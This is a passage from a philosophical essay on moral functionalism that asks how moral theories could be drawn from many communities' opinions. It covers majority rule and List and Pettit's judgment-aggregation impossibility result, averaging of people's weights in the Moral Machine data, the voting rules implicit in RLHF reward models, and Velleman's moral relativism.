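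The functionalist can reply that human beings are a much smaller group than "all possible agents" and would start from a common core. Reflection would also correct factual mistakes, such as the belief in witches, so the mature moralities of different communities would probably have more in common than their present ones do. If some differences remained, the functionalist could combine two of the remedies and count as true whatever follows from every mature morality.

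This is the most promising version of the common-core reading. It would not need complete convergence, and it could give a definite answer about slavery, since many of slavery's defenders relied on false beliefs about enslaved people. It might still give no answer about euthanasia. It would also require a list of the clauses every community would accept after reflection, but a corpus can supply only those that communities accept now.

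## Whether a majority view or several local theories would be picked out

The common core omits every clause that some community rejects, so it leaves euthanasia and many other questions open. A majority vote on each clause would settle nearly all of these questions. The theory would include the clause that euthanasia is wrong if more than half accept it, or its denial if more than half reject it. But the result depends on whether one counts people, communities or words of text.

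In a hypothetical world with five communities, 1,000 people and 1,000 web pages of equal length, people disagree about what a man should do when someone insults his father.

| Where they live | People | Web pages | Their view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plain (one community) | 550 | 100 | He must hit the person |
| The valleys (three communities) | 300 | 300 | He may, but need not |
| The city (one community) | 150 | 600 | Hitting would be wrong |

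Most people (55%) think he must hit back, but most communities (three of five) leave it up to him, and most of the writing (60%) comes from people who think hitting is wrong.

Training a language model on a corpus counts views by the number of words written, unless the trainer corrects for this. Curry and colleagues counted societies in their study of ethnographies. Moral functionalism seems to favour counting people, since a word gets its meaning from the clauses its speakers have mastered, and someone who writes ten thousand posts is still only one speaker. A trainer could move closer to counting people by giving extra weight to pages from those who write little. But so little of the web is in Amharic that a few bloggers would then represent millions of Amharic speakers who never post.

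### When majorities contradict one another

Even if everyone agrees to count people, majorities can accept a theory that nothing could make true. Take three claims:

- p: Lying is wrong.
- q: Whatever is wrong deserves punishment.
- r: Lying deserves punishment.

Three groups of equal size judge them as follows.

| | p | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Group B | accepts | rejects | rejects |
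| Group C | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Majority | accepts | accepts | rejects |

Each group's views are consistent. Group B thinks that some wrongs do not deserve punishment, and group C sees nothing wrong with lying. But on the majority theory, lying is wrong, whatever is wrong deserves punishment, and lying does not deserve punishment. No two properties could satisfy all three claims, so the theory has no realizer.

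Lewis's allowance for an imperfect fit does not help here. Reversing any one of the three majority verdicts removes the contradiction, but reversing the verdict on r gives group A's theory, reversing the verdict on q gives group B's, and reversing the verdict on p gives group C's. Each reversal overrules two thirds of the people, so the vote gives no reason to prefer one over another, and the three possible results are the same theories that the vote was meant to combine.

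Legal scholars first noticed this pattern in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002) generalised it in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. Pettit co-founded moral functionalism, but the article is about courts, committees and political parties. In one of its examples, three employees vote on whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the device would work and that the loss is bearable. Yet all three employees oppose the sacrifice, because each rejects a different premise.

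List and Pettit consider procedures that turn individuals' judgments into a collective theory, and they set three conditions:

1. Universal domain: the procedure works for any combination of opinions, provided that each person's own opinions are rational.
2. Anonymity: it makes no difference who holds which opinions.
3. Systematicity: the collective verdict on a claim depends only on who accepts that claim, and it does so in the same way for every claim.

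They prove that no procedure meeting these conditions can guarantee a collective theory that is complete, consistent and deductively closed. A theory is complete if, for every claim, it includes either the claim or its negation, and deductively closed if it includes everything that follows from it.

The example of groups A, B and C shows why. Two groups accept p, two accept q, and two accept that p and q are not both true. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters matters, so the procedure must accept all three claims or none. If it accepts all three, the theory is inconsistent. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept that p and q are both true, which implies p, a claim it did not accept. List's proof extends the argument to any group of two or more people. The problem therefore also arises under rules other than majority rule, such as one that requires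 two thirds.

### The ways out and what they cost

The theorem doesn't apply to a group that gives up one of the requirements. A group can give up universal domain, even if its members disagree, as long as they could be lined up so that, on every claim, those who accept it are all on one side and those who reject it are all on the other. With an odd number of people, the majority theory is then the theory of the person in the middle, and it is consistent because that person is. This condition is much weaker than the convergence Jackson hopes for, but groups A, B and C don't meet it. Their opinions on p and q put group A in the middle, while their opinions on r put it at one end. A single line would suit opinions that varied only from strict to lenient, for example, but Atari and colleagues needed six factors to describe people's moral concerns, so the world's population is unlikely to meet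 the condition either.

Giving up anonymity means letting one person's opinions decide, at least when majority views conflict. List and Pettit compare this to the authority of company directors, but nobody has that kind of authority over the meaning of "wrong".

A group that gives up systematicity can vote on some claims and derive the others. If the three groups vote only on p and q, they are committed to r, although two thirds of them reject it. The employees would be committed to a sacrifice that none of them supports. People would also have to agree on which claims to vote on first. A utilitarian would put general principles to the vote and derive the verdict on punishing an innocent man, while a critic of utilitarianism would put that verdict to the vote first.

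The group can also give up completeness by raising the threshold. If k claims are up for decision and the procedure accepts only those with more than (k − 1)/k of the vote, the accepted claims are always consistent. Fewer than 1/k of the people reject each accepted claim, and there are at most k such claims, so the people who reject at least one make up less than the whole group. Somebody therefore accepts them all, and that person's opinions are consistent. With three claims the threshold is two thirds, which neither p nor q exceeds. With 1,000 claims it is 99.9%. A folk morality with thousands of clauses would require near unanimity, so the procedure would accept roughly the common core.

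The remaining options are to tolerate contradictions or to ignore the consequences of what the group accepts. List and Pettit think either would make a group too irrational to act on its judgments. Neither helps the functionalist, because a Ramsey sentence conjoins all the clauses and so has all their consequences, whether or not anybody draws them.

No one knows how often majorities contradict one another about morality. The nearest research concerns cycles, in which majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that the chance of a cycle approaches 100% as the number of people judging grows. This can't hold for every kind of disagreement, because when people rank three options at random, the chance never exceeds about 9%. The chance of a cycle depends on the number of options and how opinions vary.

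### Averaging people's moral weights

A self-driving car has to act even when people disagree about what it should do. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used the Moral Machine data to build a system that decides for the car. From 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people, they estimated 23 weights for each person, one for each feature of an outcome, such as the number of pregnant women in a group. A person's score for an outcome is the sum of its features, each multiplied by that person's weight for it. The system averages each weight across people, counting everyone equally, and chooses the outcome that scores highest on these averages.

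These verdicts can't contradict one another, because they all come from a single list. But this method gives up systematicity, since the verdict on a case no longer depends only on what people think about that case. Suppose two people narrowly favour swerving, with a score of +0.2 each, and a third strongly opposes it, with −0.8. The average is (0.2 + 0.2 − 0.8) / 3 ≈ −0.13, so the verdict is against swerving even though two of the three favour it. Such reversals seem to be rare in practice. The averaged weights picked the winner of a simulated vote in 98.2% of tests with two options and 95.1% with ten. But the simulated voters were estimates based on about 14 choices per person, which is not many for 23 weights.

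Noothigattu and colleagues argue that where no ethical principles are agreed, a machine can rely on people's combined opinions. They quote the suggestion that individuals' moral mistakes may cancel out, which presupposes a right answer that doesn't depend on the vote. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) points out that anyone who judges a machine's decisions by such data is using a survey as a proxy for moral facts. A moral functionalist can defend this better than most, because on that view people's opinions help determine which facts are moral facts. But opinions do this by describing a role that some property must fill, and an average of conflicting opinions may describe a role that hardly anybody had in mind.

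Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined what averaging does to minorities. Their model has two groups, each with a single list of weights. One can picture the lists as arrows of equal length, with a wider angle between them the more the groups disagree. The averaged arrow lies between the two, and the minority's share of victories in disputed cases is

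(angle from the majority's arrow to the average) / (angle from the majority's arrow to the minority's)

If a minority makes up 25% of people and the two arrows are at right angles, the average lies 18.4° from the majority's arrow, and the minority wins 18.4/90, or about 20%, of the disputes. If the arrows are 150° apart, the average lies only 13.2° from the majority's arrow, and the minority wins about 9%. A minority therefore wins less than its proportional share of disputes, and that share shrinks as the disagreement grows.

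The minority does worse still if people can misreport their weights, because the majority can exaggerate its position and cancel out the minority's influence. Whenever the two groups settle on reports that neither has reason to change, the majority wins every dispute. Using the median of each weight instead of the average removes the incentive to exaggerate, but then the majority always wins, even when everyone is honest.

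A third method is to pick one person at random and use that person's weights. This gives the minority a chance proportional to its size, and nobody has a reason to lie. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses this method as its main example of a procedure immune to strategic voting. Some economists object that it leaves too much to chance. The method is much worse as an account of meaning, because a lottery would decide what "wrong" refers to.

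### Training on pooled preferences

Chatbot developers also combine people's moral opinions, though less openly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators see two answers to a question and pick the better one. The developers fit a reward model, which predicts these choices by giving each answer a score, and then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when annotators disagree, the standard method with unlimited data ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another answer, averaged over the other answers.

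Suppose a chatbot could reply that euthanasia is wrong, that it is acceptable, or that opinions differ. Suppose also that 60% of annotators rank "wrong" first, "opinions differ" second and "acceptable" third, while the other 40% rank "opinions differ" first, "acceptable" second and "wrong" third.

| Answer | Preferred to the other two by | Borda count | Majority contests won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 60% and 60% | 0.6 | 2 |
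| Opinions differ | 40% and 100% | 0.7 | 1 |
| Acceptable | 40% and 0% | 0.2 | 0 |

"Opinions differ" has the highest Borda count, although 60% would rather the chatbot said euthanasia was wrong. Without "acceptable", which nobody likes best, "wrong" would win by 60% to 40%. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that the Borda count favours answers that many people find tolerable over answers with intense but narrower support. They add that near-copies of an answer can also change the scores. Counting words in a corpus has a similar weakness, since a sermon that appears on a thousand websites is counted a thousand times.

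According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers first replace the annotators' split on each pair of answers with the majority's choice. The method then ranks answers by how many of these pairings they win (Copeland's rule), and "wrong" comes first. The same annotators' opinions can therefore produce a chatbot that condemns euthanasia or one that declines to judge it. *Differential Voting* (2026) likewise shows that different training objectives implement different voting rules, and proposes that developers choose the rule deliberately.

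Neither rule accounts for how much a question matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about a grant for poor students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. This is slightly more convenient for well-off students, but poor students may not find out how to pay for college. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that comparisons between answers do not in general contain enough information to recover the average benefit to everybody.

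Training can also turn a small majority into a large one. In an idealised case, Halpern and colleagues show that the chance of an answer after training is proportional to

(its chance before training) × e^(β × its score)

where β measures how strongly the training favours high scores. If 55% of annotators prefer one of two answers, the scores differ by log(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.20. Suppose the untrained model gave both answers equally often and β is 10. The odds become e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, so the trained model gives the slightly more popular answer 88% of the time. This may be part of the reason why the tuned models that Russo and colleagues tested were so one-sided on dilemmas that divided people evenly.

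*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that Borda-like training can dilute a majority's values, erase a minority's, and reward annotators who label strategically. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) is part of a line of research that aims to represent groups in proportion to their size. A chatbot that condemned euthanasia 60% of the time and otherwise replied that opinions differ would represent its annotators more fairly, but it would also reproduce their disagreement without showing which of them was right.

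### Why should the majority decide what a minority means?

A chatbot needs some way of combining opinions because it has to give an answer. Speakers of a language can go on disagreeing, so this practical reason for voting does not apply to the meaning of their words.

It makes sense to defer to the majority about how to use some words. A person who calls her divan a sofa may stop when she learns that most people don't. But a vegetarian who learns that 90% of people see nothing wrong with eating meat has no such reason to defer. Yet if the majority's view about meat helps to define "wrong", she is mistaken about what the word applies to. On this account, an abolitionist would also have been mistaken in a world where most people accepted slavery. She would have become right once the share of people who accepted it fell below half, even if it fell only because slaveholders had fewer children.

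A functionalist can soften this with Lewis's cluster theory, which requires the right property to satisfy only most of the clauses. The abolitionist could share nearly all the majority's clauses, including those about cruelty and innocent people, and slavery might have the property that best fits them. She would then be right about slavery while most people were wrong. This is a better theory, but it gives up the main attraction of the majority reading, which is that a vote on a clause settles it. It also doesn't help with groups A, B and C. Each accepts two of the majority's three verdicts, and still no property fits the majority theory best.

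### One theory per community

The local reading uses a separate theory for each community instead of one shared theory. The functionalist sorts the corpus by community, Ramsifies each part separately, and gets a different property of wrongness wherever the theories differ enough. Jackson's fallback works the same way, but it uses the theories that communities would reach on reflection, while a corpus reflects the theories they hold now.

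On this reading, the majority in a community can still outvote its minority, though foreigners can't. The average country in the trolley study was split almost in half over Footbridge, and List's proof applies to a village as well as to the world. Dividing people more finely reduces this disagreement. Groups A, B and C each have a consistent theory when kept apart, but merging any two of them produces ties on two of the three claims. However, each division also leaves fewer people who mean the same thing by "wrong", and less text from which to learn what they think. If the division goes far enough, every community has a single member, as Robinson warned about Jackson's fallback.

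The evidence doesn't favour any particular level at which to stop dividing people into groups. Awad and colleagues sorted countries into three clusters for one purpose and nine for another, and Atari and colleagues found larger differences between religions than between nations. Sorting a corpus by language is easy, but it groups English texts from Lagos with those from Glasgow, whose writers may hold different moral views.

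In *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, the philosopher J. David Velleman (2015) uses "community" for people who live near one another and so have to deal with one another often, whether or not they agree. The two brothers in Glasgow would belong to the same community even if no amount of reflection could bring them to agree. Velleman admits that real communities have vague and porous boundaries and that a person can belong to more than one, but he ignores this to keep the theory simple. Someone sorting a corpus can't ignore it, because they have to assign every page to a community and few pages reveal who the author's neighbours are.

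### What "wrong for them" says to an outsider

Velleman compares "wrong" with "tall". A man can be tall for an Mbuti but not for a Kikuyu, and it makes no sense to ask whether he is simply tall. Similarly, if the Mbuti say female circumcision is wrong and the Kikuyu say it is not, both statements may be true, the first about what is wrong for the Mbuti and the second about what is wrong for the Kikuyu.

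An obvious objection is that "wrong for the Mbuti" sounds like a line from an ethnography, which nobody has to obey. Velleman answers by comparing moral statements to directions. A pedestrian on Fifth Avenue can follow the direction "straight ahead" to Washington Square. The full statement of the same fact, that the square lies straight ahead of David Velleman at noon on a certain day, helps him only if he knows that he is Velleman and that it is noon on that day. Likewise, an Mbuti who says "that is wrong" expresses a fact about Mbuti norms in a form that can guide other Mbuti, while "wrong for the Mbuti" only reports that fact.

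A functionalist who Ramsified every community's theory would have a large collection of reports on what is wrong for each community. A Kikuyu could look up what is wrong for the Mbuti and feel no inclination to avoid it. According to the output clauses of folk morality, people tend to avoid what they believe to be wrong. A Kikuyu has no such tendency to avoid what she believes to be wrong for the Mbuti, because being wrong for the Mbuti plays the wrongness role in their theory and not in hers.

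The comparison with "tall" also suggests that moral disputes between communities should be easy to dissolve. Robinson imagines two people disagreeing about whether Vegemite is delicious until one says "It is to me!" and the other replies "Well not to me." People don't end arguments about female circumcision this way. Velleman accepts that the Kikuyu and the Mbuti still have a practical disagreement about how to treat young women, but denies that they disagree about the truth of any single claim. Elliott and Isserow would add that the two communities may still disagree about what people have reason to do, but Velleman cannot accept this because he thinks that reasons are local too.

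### Velleman's defence of plural moralities

Velleman starts by observing that people have lived by incompatible moral norms and that nobody has shown any one set to be valid for everyone. He says that these observations do not prove relativism. He wants to explain how a local norm could bind people at all, when so many local customs, such as the choice of a fork, do not.

His explanation is that people need to deal with one another, which requires understanding one another quickly, so they converge on what to admire, resent and do. This need gives reasons their force, much as gravity gives rocks their weight. Reasons can pull in different directions in different communities, just as "down" is a different direction on opposite sides of the Earth. In Greenwich Village, for example, being a widely cited scholar is a reason to be admired. A resident who admires no such scholars can justify this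 only by appealing to other attitudes that are ordinary there.

Velleman also explains why moralities resemble one another. People everywhere dislike pain and separation, and unplanned conventions tend to benefit everyone involved. He borrows Hume's example of two people in a rowing boat, who go in circles unless they pull equally hard, and so settle on an effort that suits them both. He calls a norm ubiquitous if it holds within every community, and universal only if it holds independently of any community's perspective. The incest taboo may be ubiquitous without being universal. The same could be true of the rules that Curry and colleagues found in the ethnographic record, in which case the spread of those rules would not show that one morality lies behind them.

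The rowing boat is a favourable example, because either rower can stop. Galley slaves also row in time, but the arrangement does not benefit them. Velleman allows that a way of life can be horrifying and still recognisable as a morality. He also thinks some communities are more advanced than others, but he measures this by how well their members can understand one another, and a slave society might do well by that measure. The Kikuyu may find reasons among their own norms to give up female circumcision, but on Velleman's account nothing guarantees that they will.

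Communities may not even recognise the same actions. The Javanese have a customary form of pretence called étok-étok, and the anthropologist Clifford Geertz reported that they need no reason for it. Velleman argues that outsiders who condemn it as untruthful are comparing it with truthfulness, an option the Javanese may not have in the same form. If he is right, people worldwide could not vote on claim p, that lying is wrong, until somebody had decided whether étok-étok is lying.

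Velleman declines to define morality and says only that moralities have a family resemblance. But a functionalist who replaces the moral words in the Javanese theory with variables has to say which variable corresponds to "wrong", and the only guide is how similar its role is to the role of "wrong" in English. For example, murder for money should have the property that the variable stands for, and people should tend to avoid acts they believe have it. The local reading therefore still requires some shared clauses, though far fewer than the common-core reading. These clauses would identify the Javanese word that corresponds to "wrong", and the rest of the Javanese theory would determine what that word refers to.
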